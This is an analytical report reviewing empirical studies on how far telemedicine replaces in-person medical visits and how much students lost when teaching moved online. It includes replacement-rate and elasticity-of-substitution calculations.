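In the first group, 100 online consultations replace 100 clinic visits but lead to about 21 other in-person encounters, a net reduction of 79. In the second group, the net reduction is only 27. The estimates for each group are imprecise, and the 45% rise in cost is not significantly different from zero. But Dahlstrand and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that going online changes costs equally in both groups. Other estimates of the saving for the first group are as high as 57%, so "about half" is a fair summary.

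The patients in the study were 35 years old on average, compared with about 50 for primary care patients in the region of Scania. Most lived in cities, and they had chosen a provider known for online care. When Dahlstrand and colleagues gave more weight to the patients who resembled Scania's, the average saving became an extra cost of 31%, with a very wide margin of error. The nurses had also filtered out the mildest cases. Patients who went straight to an online doctor were far less likely to need an in-person revisit, so online care probably works better for them than for the main sample.

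### How sorting flatters online care

Dahlstrand and colleagues also ran ordinary regressions on the same consultations, controlling for patients' age, background, past illnesses and type of complaint. Most observational studies of telemedicine rely on similar comparisons. These regressions made online care look much better than the instrumental-variable estimates did.

| Effect of going online | Ordinary regression | Instrumental variable |
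| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of consultation | −26 minutes | −15 minutes |
| Chance of a specific diagnosis | +3 points | −12 points |
| Chance of an emergency visit within 30 days | +1.5 points | +11 points |
| Chance of another primary care visit within 30 days | +11 points | +31 points |
| Total cost | −34% | −7% |

The likely explanation is that nurses sent simpler cases online, and the records don't fully capture how simple a case was. A health service that relied on the ordinary regression would expect to cut costs by a third and would fail to anticipate most of the extra emergency visits.

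The gap is large for every outcome in the table, and bias in the ordinary regression is probably most of it. The rest may arise because the two methods cover different patients. The ordinary regression includes the easy cases that any nurse would send online, and an online consultation may do these patients no harm. The instrumental variable covers only borderline patients, for whom the choice is harder.

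### Larger studies without random assignment

Several very large comparisons come from Kaiser Permanente, a US health system with over 4 million members in Northern California. Reed, Huang and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.2 million primary care visits between 2016 and 2018 in *Treatment and Follow-up Care Associated With Patient-Scheduled Primary Care Telemedicine*. Patients booked online and chose an office, video or telephone visit. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, 24.5% of office visits led to another office visit within a week, compared with 25.4% of video visits and 26.0% of telephone visits. About 1.3% of patients went to an emergency department, whether their first visit was in the office or by video.

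Telemedicine may look like an almost perfect substitute in these figures partly because patients chose the mode themselves, and people who expected to need an examination presumably chose the office. The Swedish ordinary regression, which had the same weakness, also showed only a small rise in emergency visits. Doctors at Kaiser ordered tests or scans in 59% of office visits but only 29% of video visits, which could mean that video patients had simpler problems or that their doctors missed things.

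The gap in return visits widened when remote care became common. *Telemedicine versus in-person primary care* (Reed, Huang and colleagues, 2023) covered 2.4 million visits by adults from April to December 2021, about half of them remote. The share who returned in person within a week was 1.3% after an office visit, 6.2% after video and 7.6% after a telephone call, according to a news summary, *In-Person Return Visits Increased After Telemedicine Primary Care Visits* (Gotkine, 2023). These rates are much lower than in the earlier study, which counted every kind of office visit, so unrelated appointments may have hidden the difference there.

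Children show the same pattern. Casey, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Health Care Utilization With Telemedicine and In-Person Visits in Pediatric Primary Care*, found that 4.3% of children returned in person within a week of seeing a Kaiser paediatrician in person, compared with 14.4% after a video visit and 15.1% after a phone call. Almost half of the returns after remote visits came within a day, probably because the paediatrician wanted to examine the child. Hospital admissions were no higher after remote visits. About 85% of the children seen remotely did not need an in-person visit that week.

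Sorting can also make telemedicine look worse. *Healthcare Utilization Differences Among Primary Care Patients Using Telemedicine* compares 650,000 US veterans who used video with 1.7 million who saw doctors only in person. The video users had about a third more emergency visits in the week after an appointment. But they also saw their primary care doctors more often, so they may have been sicker to begin with, and the comparison does not adjust for this.

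### Which conditions suit a screen

Kalwani, Koos and colleagues (2025) used a method close to the Swedish one in *Impact of Initial Cardiology Telemedicine Evaluation on Follow-Up Visits for Common Conditions*, a study of 5,528 new patients of 40 cardiology clinicians at Stanford. A coordinator offered each patient the next free appointment, and some clinicians worked entirely by telemedicine while others never used it. The researchers used the clinician's share of remote appointments as the instrument.

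The effect of starting remotely depended heavily on why the patient came. Over the next six months:

- Patients with chest pain, breathlessness, palpitations or dizziness had 30 to 37 more follow-up visits per 100 patients.
- Patients with coronary artery disease had about 30 fewer, and those with abnormal cholesterol or other blood fats about 25 fewer.
- Patients with high blood pressure, heart failure or an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation showed no significant change.

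Across all conditions, the effect was 5.5 extra visits per 100 patients, which is not significantly different from zero. Large effects in opposite directions had cancelled out, so the average alone would wrongly suggest that online and in-person consultations are interchangeable.

The Stanford design is weaker than the Swedish one because patients could turn down the first offer and wait for an appointment in the other mode, and because clinicians chose how much telemedicine to do. Kalwani and colleagues checked that clinicians who later used more telemedicine had not had different follow-up rates before the pandemic. The outcome is also ambiguous, because fewer follow-ups for coronary disease could mean efficient care or neglect.

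Chronic conditions often suit remote care because the doctor already knows the diagnosis and mainly needs test results. *Telemedicine's Impact on Diabetes Care During the COVID‐19 Pandemic* links remote visits to more frequent blood-sugar tests and better blood-sugar control. The benefit was greatest for patients whose blood sugar was already under control, so it may partly reflect well-organised patients keeping their appointments.

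Talking therapy should be the easiest service to move, since it rarely involves a physical examination. In Kaiser's 2021 data, the gap in return visits between office and telephone appointments was smallest for mental health and largest for acute pain. Most of the children's mental health visits were already remote. Zhao and Zhao (2026) reviewed 149 studies in *Telemedicine as a substitute for in-person primary care* and rated the potential for remote counselling as moderate to high when the patient's risk is stable. They advise more caution in a crisis, when there is a risk of self-harm, or while patient and therapist are still getting to know each other.

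This evidence on therapy is mostly about who used remote care and whether they came back, so it doesn't show whether they recovered as well as they would have in a therapist's office. Zhao and Zhao's review probably missed many relevant trials, because they did not include "telemedicine" in their database search terms.

### What this means for a single σ

None of these studies measures the mode elasticity, because none varies the relative price of online and in-person care. But the Swedish costs show how an insurer seeking the cheapest care would respond to a change in price. The calculation below takes the estimates for the two patient groups at face value.

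| Total cost per patient, in kronor | Start at the clinic | Start online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No recent hospital or emergency care | 3,160 | 1,860 |
| Some recent care | 3,630 | 5,270 |

The insurer sends the first group online and the second to the clinic. This costs 22% less than sending everyone to the clinic.

Suppose the 500-kronor online consultation becomes free. The first group already consults online. For the second group, starting online would then cost 4,770 kronor, still more than the clinic, so nobody switches and σ is zero. If the price rises instead, nobody switches until it reaches about 1,800 kronor, when the whole first group moves to the clinic at once and σ is infinite.

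Real patients differ within each group, so the change would be more gradual. But σ would still depend on how many patients are close to the point where the two modes cost the same, and that number changes with the price. Patients also have their own costs, about 700 kronor for a clinic consultation and 220 for an online one, including fees, travel and lost working time, so they may choose online care more often than the insurer would like. The degree of replacement also varies by illness. Among young Swedes it was highest for respiratory infections, according to Patient Care Online's *Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine Replaces About Half of In-Person Visits Among Young Adults* (2026).

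A researcher would get a high σ by measuring it while the patients who are easy to treat remotely were moving online. Using that σ in a CES formula to predict what happens when online doctors become a hundred times as plentiful would be a mistake, because the remaining patients need to be examined in person. On the Swedish estimates, if those patients started online, they would still need 73 in-person encounters for every 100 clinic visits replaced, however cheap the online doctor was.

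## Does telemedicine replace in-person visits or add to them?

The Swedish patients whom Dahlstrand and colleagues studied would all have seen a doctor somehow, because a nurse had already decided that they needed one. Most people who open a health app have not been screened this way. Someone with a mild cough may book a ten-minute video call, though she would never have travelled to a clinic about it. Her call may be as good as an in-person visit, but it adds to the total number of consultations because she would not have had one otherwise.

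The replacement rate is the number of in-person visits that disappear for each extra remote visit. A rate of 100% means that remote visits only replace in-person ones, and 0% means that they are all additional. The rate affects both cost and doctors' time. In Sweden, an online consultation cost about a quarter as much as a clinic visit, so leaving aside the cost of follow-up care, it saves money only if the replacement rate is above 25%. Published estimates go as low as 12%, while data from Israel imply about 80%.

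### Four weeks in Israel

Clalit Health Services insures and treats more than half of Israel's population. Before the pandemic, its members generally had to see their regular doctor in person, and only 6% of primary care visits were remote. By mid-April 2020, during the first lockdown, about 40% were remote, mostly by telephone. Israel then reopened unusually fast. By late May, schools, shopping centres and restaurants were open and very few people were catching the virus.

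Zeltzer, Einav and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Increased Access to Telemedicine*, studied the four weeks from 11 May to 7 June 2020. They ranked 4,293 primary care doctors by how readily each had switched to remote visits during the lockdown, adjusting for differences in their patients, and split them at the median. Patients whose regular doctor was in the upper half had 30% of their primary care visits remotely in those four weeks, compared with 8% for other patients. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups' care had changed since before the lockdown.

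Patients with more access to telemedicine were 3.5% more likely to start a new episode of primary care, meaning a visit with no other care in the previous two weeks. The average cost of an episode over the next 30 days was 5% lower. Some of that drop reflects the larger number of episodes, which alone would lower the average by 3.4% if the extra ones cost almost nothing. But total health spending per member also fell by about 3%, which extra mild cases can't explain.

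These figures imply a high replacement rate. Suppose patients with little access to telemedicine make 100 visits, 8 of them remote. If patients with more access make 3.5% more visits, 30% of them remote, they make about 31 remote visits and 72.5 in-person ones. The 23 extra remote visits then replace between 19 and 20 in-person visits, a rate of about 85%. Follow-up visits within a week also rose by 8%, mostly with the same doctor, and counting those lowers the rate to about 77%.

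The reopening makes this design cleaner than most. In most countries telemedicine grew while people were avoiding clinics, so a fall in in-person visits could mean either that remote care had replaced them or that patients were afraid of infection. In Israel that May, patients were able to visit clinics and did, and doctors were seeing nearly as many people as before the pandemic. The comparison also doesn't depend on which patients chose a remote visit, because the researchers grouped people by the doctor they had mostly seen in 2019.

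One weakness is that patients of doctors who avoided telemedicine may have put off more care during the lockdown and caught up in May. That would raise visits in the comparison group and hide some of the additional demand from telemedicine. Zeltzer and colleagues found similar results for conditions that people can't easily put off, and again in spring 2021, when most Israelis had been vaccinated. The setting may be a more important limitation. Clalit's doctors decide whether to offer remote visits and receive no extra pay for extra visits, so they had little reason to encourage them.

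### Apps that sell consultations

For years, the best-known estimate for companies that offer a doctor on demand was that 12% of their remote visits replaced in-person visits and the other 88% were additional. In the 2017 study behind it, Ashwood and colleagues looked at Californian public employees with coughs, colds and similar infections. They matched people who used such a service with people who didn't and compared how the two groups' use of care changed.

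That estimate is probably too low, for a reason that *An App Call a Day Keeps the Patient Away* (Ellegård, Kjellsson and Mattisson, 2021) explains. People call an online doctor when they fall ill, and matching on past records can't identify a comparison patient who fell ill in the same week. A user with a bad cold may also visit a clinic, while her healthy match visits nobody. The online consultation then seems to have replaced no clinic visits, even if the user would otherwise have made two.

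Ellegård and colleagues avoid this problem in their own study by comparing people in the 120 days before and after their 20th birthday. In 2018, Swedes could consult the main app companies free until they turned 20, after which the fee was about €25. The study covers Stockholm and Västra Götaland, the region around Gothenburg. Other things also change at 20, including the fee for clinic visits in Västra Götaland, so the researchers subtracted the change in clinic visits among people who had turned 20 before the apps took off.

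Online consultations fell by half, from about 0.30 to 0.15 per person per year, while in-person visits to doctors rose by 0.067. This gives a replacement rate of 45% (0.067/0.15), and the standard error implies a range of roughly 6% to 84%. The published 2026 version has almost the same estimate, according to Patient Care Online.

For respiratory infections, the subject of the Californian study, online consultations replaced in-person ones completely. For skin problems and for genital and reproductive health, the researchers found no significant replacement. Part of the reason is that midwives usually handle contraception in Swedish clinics, so there is no doctor's visit to replace. Clinic nurses can also tell callers with minor complaints to look after themselves, whereas the app companies earn a fee for every consultation.

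Only about 8% of the additional consultations involved a patient who saw an online doctor and then had to be seen in person anyway. Nearly half were single contacts with no follow-up within two weeks, which is consistent with people asking about things they would otherwise have ignored. The University of Gothenburg's *Online Doctors*, a summary of the published paper, adds that young men went to youth clinics more often, perhaps after an online doctor dealt with a question about sexual health.

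Ellegård and colleagues estimate that an online consultation costs 36% as much to provide as one in person. Because 45% of online consultations replace an in-person visit, the savings on those visits roughly cover the cost of providing all the online consultations. Taxpayers gain less, because the regions paid the companies about twice what a consultation cost to provide.

### Total visits in the United States

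If most telehealth visits were additional, total visits should have risen most where telehealth grew most. *The volume of outpatient office visits did not increase* (Lee, Chun and colleagues, 2025) tests this using every traditional Medicare claim from January 2019 to June 2024, covering 60 million patients and 539 million visits. Medicare is the US public insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. The paper compares medical specialties by how much telehealth they used from 2021 onwards.

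| Specialties | Telehealth share of visits, 2021–24 | Change in total visits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eyes, ears, bones and joints, plastic surgery | 5.3% | −14% |
| Primary care and most other medicine | 9.1% | −17% |
| Psychiatry and psychology | 43.8% | −18% |

Visits fell everywhere, and slightly more where telehealth was common. In psychiatry and psychology, the average county had about 3,260 visits a month before the pandemic, nearly all in person. Afterwards it had about 1,510 in person and 1,170 remote. Lee and colleagues conclude that telehealth mostly substituted for in-person visits.

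The paper's own explanation for the result weakens that conclusion. Most clinicians work to a fixed timetable, and therapists were scarce before the pandemic. If a therapist's week is full, a remote appointment has to take the place of another appointment, whatever patients want. The total number of appointments then measures how many hours therapists work and is weak evidence of whether patients see a video call as a replacement for a visit. Comparing eye surgeons with psychiatrists also assumes that the pandemic would otherwise have changed both in the same way.

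Data on individual therapists are consistent with limited therapist capacity. Jorem, Wilcock and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Health Specialist Telemedicine Uptake and Patient Location*, followed 17,742 mental health specialists who treated Medicare patients. Between 2018 and 2023, the share of visits with patients 20 miles or more away rose only 2.6 percentage points more among specialists who went fully remote than among those who stayed mostly in person. The share with rural patients rose only 0.9 points more. A sizeable part of the change came from existing patients who had moved house. If telehealth mainly brought in people who had been unable to reach a therapist, the fully remote specialists should have gained many distant patients.

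Mafi, Vangala and colleagues (2026), in *Telemedicine Adoption, US Ambulatory Visits, and Total Medical Spending, 2019-2023*, compared 306 US hospital markets instead of specialties, using data on 3 million adults with all the main types of insurance. In 2020, telemedicine accounted for 41% of visits in the fifth of markets that used it most and 2.5% in the fifth that used it least. From 2019 to 2021–23, visits fell 2.4% more in the high-use markets, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.1% fewer to 3.6% more. Spending fell 0.5% more, with an interval from 13.1% lower to 13.9% higher.

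How much this rules out depends on how far apart the regions stayed in their use of telemedicine after 2020, because telemedicine made up only 9.8% of all visits over the whole period. If the gap in the later years was ten percentage points, an increase in visits of at most 3.6% means a replacement rate of at least 65%. If the gap was five points, the minimum is only about 30%. Either minimum would exclude the 12% replacement rate from California.

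The two groups of patients also lived in very different places. Over half of the low-use group lived in rural areas and 60% lived in the Midwest, while 94% of the high-use group lived in urban areas and more than half lived in the Northeast. The count also excludes mental health visits, because their trends in the two groups already differed before the pandemic. Excluding them was sound, but it removes the kind of care in which telehealth is most common.

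Other American studies find some additional visits. Lee and colleagues cite two analyses in which areas with high telehealth use had more total contacts with clinicians, and a comparison of health systems that found a small increase. *Does Paying the Same Sustain Telehealth*, a review of state laws that make insurers pay doctors equally for remote and in-person visits, cites a study of 29,204 privately insured workers in which such laws raised both telehealth and total visits. *Impact of Telehealth and Process Virtualization on Healthcare Utilization* (Ayabakan et al., 2023) found that a telehealth visit reduced outpatient visits over the next 30 days by 0.15, or 13.6%. This is compatible with a low replacement rate, because an additional telehealth visit can still prevent some later visits.

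For Americans seeing their usual doctors, these results suggest that replacement outweighs addition, though they don't settle by how much.

### When Medicare stopped paying

Medicare's pandemic rules on telehealth expired with the previous budget on 1 October 2025, when the US government shut down because Congress had not passed a new one. The pre-pandemic rules returned, according to *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities Have Expired* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Foley & Lardner. They limited where patients could be and which clinicians could treat them remotely, and required periodic in-person visits for mental health care. The lapse lasted until 13 November.

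Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown*, measured the early effect in records from health systems that use Epic's software. In the first 17 days of October, the telemedicine share of visits was 24% lower than in the previous three months for patients in traditional Medicare and 13% lower for those in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that members can choose instead. In several states, including Florida and New York, the share fell by nearly 40% or more.

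Nobody seems to have published a count of whether in-person visits rose to make up for the fall in telehealth, and telehealth's share of visits can't show whether they did. Telehealth had been about 5% of Medicare visits, so a 24% fall takes it to 3.8%. If every lost remote visit became an office visit, total visits stayed the same and in-person visits rose by 1.3%. If none of the lost visits were replaced, in-person visits did not change and total visits fell by about the same percentage. To find out which happened, researchers would have to detect a change of about one visit in 80 over a few weeks in autumn.

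Reports from the time describe some remote visits being moved in person and some patients going without care. According to Michigan Medicine's *With telehealth coverage on the brink*, letters warned patients that they might owe the full cost of a remote visit, or told them that the clinic was cancelling it, postponing it or converting it to an in-person one. In The Hospitalist's *Physicians Face Medicare Telehealth Woes Amid Federal Government Shutdown*, one doctor says of many patients that "it's either virtual care or no care at all". Alliance for Connected Care's *Medicare Telehealth Impact Statements January 2026* (2026) comes from a group that campaigns for telehealth and so naturally collects the worst cases. It includes a patient with a weak immune system who missed an immunology appointment and did not get the order for her treatment.

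### When travelling was dangerous

In June 2025 Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities after Israel attacked its nuclear sites. Three struck within a mile of Sheba Medical Center, the country's largest hospital, in a single week. *Maintaining ambulatory care capacity through telemedicine during wartime* (Shapira, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) compares outpatient visits on seven working days of the war with the same period in 2024. In-person visits fell from 63,119 to 43,680, and telemedicine visits rose from 3,350 to 9,478. The extra remote visits made up for about 30% of the lost in-person ones.

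This 30% measures how much of a sudden loss of in-person visits telemedicine could cover, not the share of remote visits that replaced in-person ones. Most of the extra remote visits probably replaced an in-person one, because staff went through the coming week's appointments and offered telemedicine by default to patients whose doctors thought it suitable. The hospital's counts for each department show that the share telemedicine could cover depended on the kind of medicine.

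| Department | In-person visits lost | Remote visits gained | Share of the loss made up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychiatry | 922 | 767 | 83% |
| Paediatrics | 2,546 | 1,503 | 59% |
| Cancer care | 3,129 | 1,685 | 54% |
| Internal medicine | 3,451 | 1,040 | 30% |
| Surgery | 3,704 | 256 | 7% |
| Rehabilitation | 1,796 | 75 | 4% |

Sheba had run a telehealth unit since 2020, so these figures are probably near the most that a hospital could manage at a day's notice. But some of the missing patients may not have wanted a remote visit. The war lasted only 12 days, and many people presumably preferred to wait and see their surgeon in July.

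### Which shock is closest to a change in price?

The replacement rate depends on σ between remote and in-person visits, but also on how much the total demand for consultations responds to price. Call that second elasticity ε (epsilon). With a CES formula, a 1% rise in the price of remote visits changes in-person visits by:

s × (σ − ε) percent

Here s is the remote share of what patients spend on consultations, including their time. When the price of remote visits rises, some patients switch to the clinic and others give up on seeing a doctor. The first effect depends on σ and the second on ε, so remote visits replace in-person ones only if σ is larger than ε. The table applies the formula to a small change in price, assuming that a fifth of consultations are remote, as among young Swedes in 2018, and that both kinds cost the patient the same.

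| σ | ε | Replacement rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 44% |
| 2 | 1 | 44% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 44% |
| 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% |

A replacement rate of about 45% fits an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, 2 or 5 equally well. To estimate σ, researchers also need to know how much the price changed.

In the Israeli study of 2020, both kinds of visit were free, so no price changed. Some patients gained an option that others lacked. The war made going to hospital more burdensome, but nobody knows by how much. At Sheba, the ratio of remote to in-person visits roughly quadrupled. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1, the danger made a hospital trip four times as burdensome for patients. If σ is 5, it made the trip only a third more burdensome. The hospital was also changing what it offered, so the ratio partly reflects managers' decisions.

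A change in insurance coverage comes closer to isolating the effect of price, because it changes what a patient pays for a remote visit but not her illness, the journey or the technology. The Medicare figures give only telemedicine's share of visits, but that is enough to calculate the ratio of remote to in-person visits needed for σ. The price that patients expected to pay is unknown, however. Suppose a patient normally pays $20 for a $100 visit. If she was sure she would have to pay the full $100, her price rose fivefold, and the fall in the telemedicine share implies a σ of about 0.2. If she thought there was only a one in ten chance of a full bill, her expected price rose from $20 to $28, and σ is about 0.85.

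The second patient is more realistic. Medicare was holding claims in case Congress restored the coverage, which it did, with back payment for the visits that had gone ahead. In February 2026 Congress extended the coverage to the end of 2027. Mehrotra and colleagues think telehealth use declined because clinicians doubted they would get paid. Many patients never faced a price because their doctors cancelled the appointment. Use also fell among Medicare Advantage patients, whose private plans can cover telehealth on their own terms, which suggests that some clinics cut back for everyone. To that extent, the lapse reduced the supply of telehealth.

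The Swedish fee is a smaller event but a much better experiment on price, since the amount and the date were both known in advance. If the 0.30 online consultations a year were a fifth of the total, young people were also making about 1.2 in-person visits. The fee then cut the ratio of online to in-person consultations by about 53%. What σ that implies depends on what a free online consultation already cost the patient in time and trouble:

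- At €10, the fee multiplied the price by 3.5, and σ is about 0.6.
- At €25, it doubled the price, and σ is about 1.1.
- At €50, it raised the price by half, and σ is about 1.8.

For a short video call, €10 seems more realistic than €50. The calculation ignores the clinic fee that began on the same birthday in Västra Götaland, and including it would raise σ somewhat. A σ of around 1 for 20-year-olds is well below the 3.56 that Davis and colleagues estimated for days worked at home and at the office.

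## How much did students learn when teaching moved online?

Most American schoolchildren could not choose how they were taught in the autumn of 2020. Local school districts decided whether classes would be in person, online, or a mix of both. Neighbouring districts often decided differently, so economists could compare them. Children whose schools stayed online all year fell well behind children whose schools opened, and the gap was widest in poor areas. Online teaching itself probably explains between a quarter and a half of the total loss in maths, with the rest due to the pandemic and to conditions at home.

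### Two studies of American schools

Jack, Halloran and colleagues (2023), in *Pandemic Schooling Mode and Student Test Scores*, studied pass rates on state tests for grades 3 to 8, roughly ages 8 to 14, in 11 states. Between 2019 and 2021 the pass rate fell 12.8 percentage points in maths and 6.8 in English. In maths it fell 34 points in Virginia, where districts offered full-time classroom teaching for less than a tenth of the year, and under 4 points in Wyoming, where they offered it for 86% of the year.

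Virginia and Wyoming differ in many other ways, so Jack and colleagues compared districts within the same commuting zone, where people live and work under similar infection rates, restrictions and job losses. Pass rates fell 13.4 percentage points less in maths, and 8.3 points less in English, in fully in-person districts than in fully virtual ones. Districts with hybrid timetables avoided about half of the extra loss in maths.

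These figures probably understate the harm of a year online. Jack and colleagues counted a district as in-person if it offered classroom teaching, even though some families kept their children at home. More pupils also skipped the tests in virtual districts, and in several states the absentees came disproportionately from groups that usually score low. The researchers adjusted for how many pupils took the tests, but they could not tell which pupils were missing.

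A pass rate is also a crude measure of learning, because it changes only when a child crosses the pass mark. If many children score just above the mark, a small loss of knowledge produces a large fall in the pass rate. *The Consequences of Remote and Hybrid Instruction During the Pandemic* (Goldhaber, Kane and colleagues, 2022) uses test scores instead, for 2.1 million pupils in about 10,000 schools. The pupils took a computer test that gets harder or easier depending on their answers, nearly all of them at school.

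Goldhaber and colleagues used pupils' gains between autumn 2017 and autumn 2019 to predict how much each pupil would gain between autumn 2019 and autumn 2021, given their starting score, race and school. They counted any shortfall as a loss. Pupils in poor schools were progressing more slowly before the pandemic, and this method keeps that gap out of the estimate.

Even where schools taught in person throughout 2020–21, pupils ended up about 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out scores are) below their predicted maths score. The table shows the further loss from a full year of hybrid or remote teaching. Goldhaber and colleagues classed a school as low-poverty if under 25% of its pupils qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, and as high-poverty if over 75% did.

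| School | Extra maths loss, hybrid all year | Extra maths loss, remote all year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-poverty | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Middle | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| High-poverty | 0.15 | 0.36 |

High-poverty schools also stayed remote about five and a half weeks longer than low-poverty schools. This explains 30% of their additional learning loss, and their larger loss per remote or hybrid week explains about half. Where schools stayed open, the maths gap between high- and low-poverty schools did not widen. Reading losses were smaller, but the reading gap widened somewhat even in open schools, perhaps because children learn more of their reading at home.

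The results by race are consistent with this. Black and Hispanic pupils lost only 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations more than white pupils in the same school, so most of the widening in racial gaps came from differences between the schools pupils attended. Jack and colleagues estimate that in-person teaching protected maths scores about twice as much in a district where all pupils were Black as in one where none were. Their estimate for low-income pupils is in the same direction but too imprecise to be conclusive.

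### From standard deviations to weeks of learning

If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of pupils are within one standard deviation of the average. An average pupil who loses 0.2 standard deviations drops from the 50th percentile to the 42nd, and one who loses 0.36 drops to the 36th.

To turn such a loss into weeks, researchers need to know how fast pupils normally learn. Districts give the test Goldhaber used at different points in the school year, so the company that makes it can measure how much scores rise with each extra week of teaching. If pupils gain 0.025 standard deviations a week, a loss of 0.2 is eight weeks of learning, or a fifth of a 40-week year. By this measure, among districts that were mostly remote or hybrid, high-poverty ones lost just under 40% of a school year in maths and low-poverty ones lost 27%. Districts that stayed in person lost 15 to 20%.

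Weeks are easier to picture than standard deviations, but they can mislead. Older pupils usually progress more slowly, so the same drop in score equals more weeks of learning at 14 than at 8. Making up ten lost weeks may also cost more than ten ordinary weeks of school. Goldhaber and colleagues treat the ordinary cost as a minimum, because teachers charge more for overtime and tired children learn less.

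### Online lessons at a military academy

Neither study of schools can fully separate the effect of remote teaching from the pandemic's other disruptions. Goldhaber and colleagues acknowledge that family stress might have both lowered scores and persuaded officials to keep schools shut. A cleaner test would randomly assign students to online or in-person classes while the rest of their lives stayed the same. West Point, the US Army's officer academy, came close to that in autumn 2020.

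*Zooming to Class* (Kofoed, Gebhart and colleagues, 2024) studied 551 cadets taking a compulsory introduction to economics. Their academy randomly assigned each cadet to an online or a classroom section, and all 12 instructors taught both kinds. All the cadets lived on campus, followed the same syllabus and took their final exam on a computer in their rooms. Software marked the exams.

Cadets in the online sections earned final grades 0.215 standard deviations lower than those in classroom sections, about the difference between an A− and a B+. *Zooming to Class Slows Student Learning*, in Education Next, reports a gap of 0.13 standard deviations on the final exam alone. The exam is the better measure of learning, because cadets earned marks on homework just for finishing it. Some of the gap may also come from class size, since online sections held up to 18 cadets and classroom sections only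 12.

Weaker students lost more than stronger ones. Online teaching lowered final grades by 0.27 standard deviations for cadets in the bottom quarter by school record, 0.15 for those with above-average records, and 0.45 for those who had already served as soldiers. Online cadets rated their concentration at 3.0 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for classroom cadets. The following term the academy gave weaker students priority for classroom places, and it raised the online cadets' grades by about 1.7 points to make up for the difference.

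Kofoed and colleagues regard their estimate of the learning loss as a lower bound for other students, because cadets are unusually disciplined and had neither jobs nor money worries. But the cadets' instructors had little time to adapt their teaching for online classes, so the loss could be larger than it would be in a well-designed online course.

### Online courses before the pandemic

Earlier studies of universities help with that last question, because the teachers had chosen to teach online and had time to prepare. Kofoed and colleagues summarise several of them in a draft of their paper. Figlio, Rush and Yin (2013) randomly assigned volunteers in one economics course to watch lectures either live or online. Live lectures raised grades for men, Hispanic students and low achievers.

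Alpert, Couch and Harmon (2016) compared three versions of an introductory course. Students in the fully online version scored 5 to 10 points lower on the final exam than those in the classroom, while students in a blend of the two did about as well as the classroom group. *In-person versus online instruction* (2023), a later study of an economics course, interprets results like the blended group's as a sign that colleges could save money by moving part of a course online without harming learning.

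Cacault and colleagues ran a larger experiment at a Swiss university, giving students access to live-streamed lectures in some weeks but not others. Streaming improved the grades of able students and lowered those of weaker ones. It also made students less likely to attend in person, so offering a remote option can hurt some people.

Bettinger and colleagues (2017) had far more data but no random assignment. They studied over two million course enrolments by about 230,000 students at a for-profit university that taught the same courses online and on campus. They used the distance from a student's home to the nearest campus as an instrumental variable, because students who live far away are more likely to study online. This is valid only if distance affects grades in no other way. Taking a course online lowered the grade by 0.44 points on a four-point scale, or about a third of a standard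 deviation, and students were also less likely to graduate.

| Setting | What researchers measured | Effect of online teaching, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| West Point, 2020 (Kofoed and colleagues) | Final exam | −0.13 |
| West Point, 2020 (Kofoed and colleagues) | Final grade | −0.215 |
| For-profit university, before 2020 (Bettinger and colleagues) | Course grade | About −0.33 |
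| Low-poverty schools, 2020–21 (Goldhaber and colleagues) | Maths test, remote all year | −0.20 |
| High-poverty schools, 2020–21 (Goldhaber and colleagues) | Maths test, remote all year | −0.36 |

### How much of the school loss was due to the screen?

A high-poverty school that stayed remote all year ended about 0.53 standard deviations below its predicted maths score. Of this, 0.17 was a loss that in-person schools also suffered. Staying remote added a loss of 0.20 even in well-off schools, and a further 0.16 in high-poverty schools.

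The loss in well-off schools is close to what West Point cadets lost, even though the cadets still had friends nearby, quiet rooms and good internet. Online delivery alone could therefore account for all of it. If so, online delivery explains over half of the total loss in a remote low-poverty school and nearly 40% in a high-poverty one. With the smaller West Point figure, from the final exam, the shares are about 35% and 25%.

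These shares are rough. Cadets are a selected group, so their scores probably vary less than those of all American children, and a drop of 0.13 standard deviations among them is a smaller loss of knowledge than the same drop among children. But cadets are also adults who can manage their own time. Jack and colleagues found larger effects in the younger grades, which suggests that online teaching itself does more harm to young children.

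The 0.17 loss in schools that stayed open reflects some remote teaching as well as illness and stress, because it includes the part of spring 2020 when every school taught remotely.

The cause of the extra loss in poor schools is less clear. Many children there lacked a laptop, a reliable connection or an adult at home during lessons, all of which online teaching depends on. Online teaching itself may explain some of the loss, since the weakest West Point cadets also lost the most, though all cadets had identical equipment. But online teaching had almost no effect on Black cadets, while Jack and colleagues found that open schools helped most in districts with many Black pupils. This suggests that much of the extra harm came from the children's circumstances and schools.

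Teachers' lack of preparation probably explains less of the loss. The for-profit university in Bettinger's study had taught online for years, and its students still lost at least as much as the cadets did. Experience with online teaching evidently isn't enough to prevent the loss, though the university's courses may have been poor in other ways.

### Online tutoring

Online teaching has produced much better results one-to-one than with a whole class. In spring 2020, while Italian schools were closed, Carlana and La Ferrara recruited volunteer university students to tutor struggling middle-school pupils online. They randomly assigned tutors to some of the pupils whom schools had put forward. *Apart but Connected* (2021) reports that the tutoring raised academic performance by 0.26 standard deviations and improved the children's wellbeing.

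Gortazar, Hupkau and Roldán-Monés (2024) found the same gain of 0.26 in maths in Spain, where qualified teachers tutored disadvantaged pupils online in pairs for eight weeks after schools had reopened. Robinson, Loeb and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains in a larger American trial, which studied about 2,000 children in Texas, from kindergarten to second grade, who had online reading tutors during the school day. Their reading improved by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations, with larger gains for children who had a tutor to themselves.

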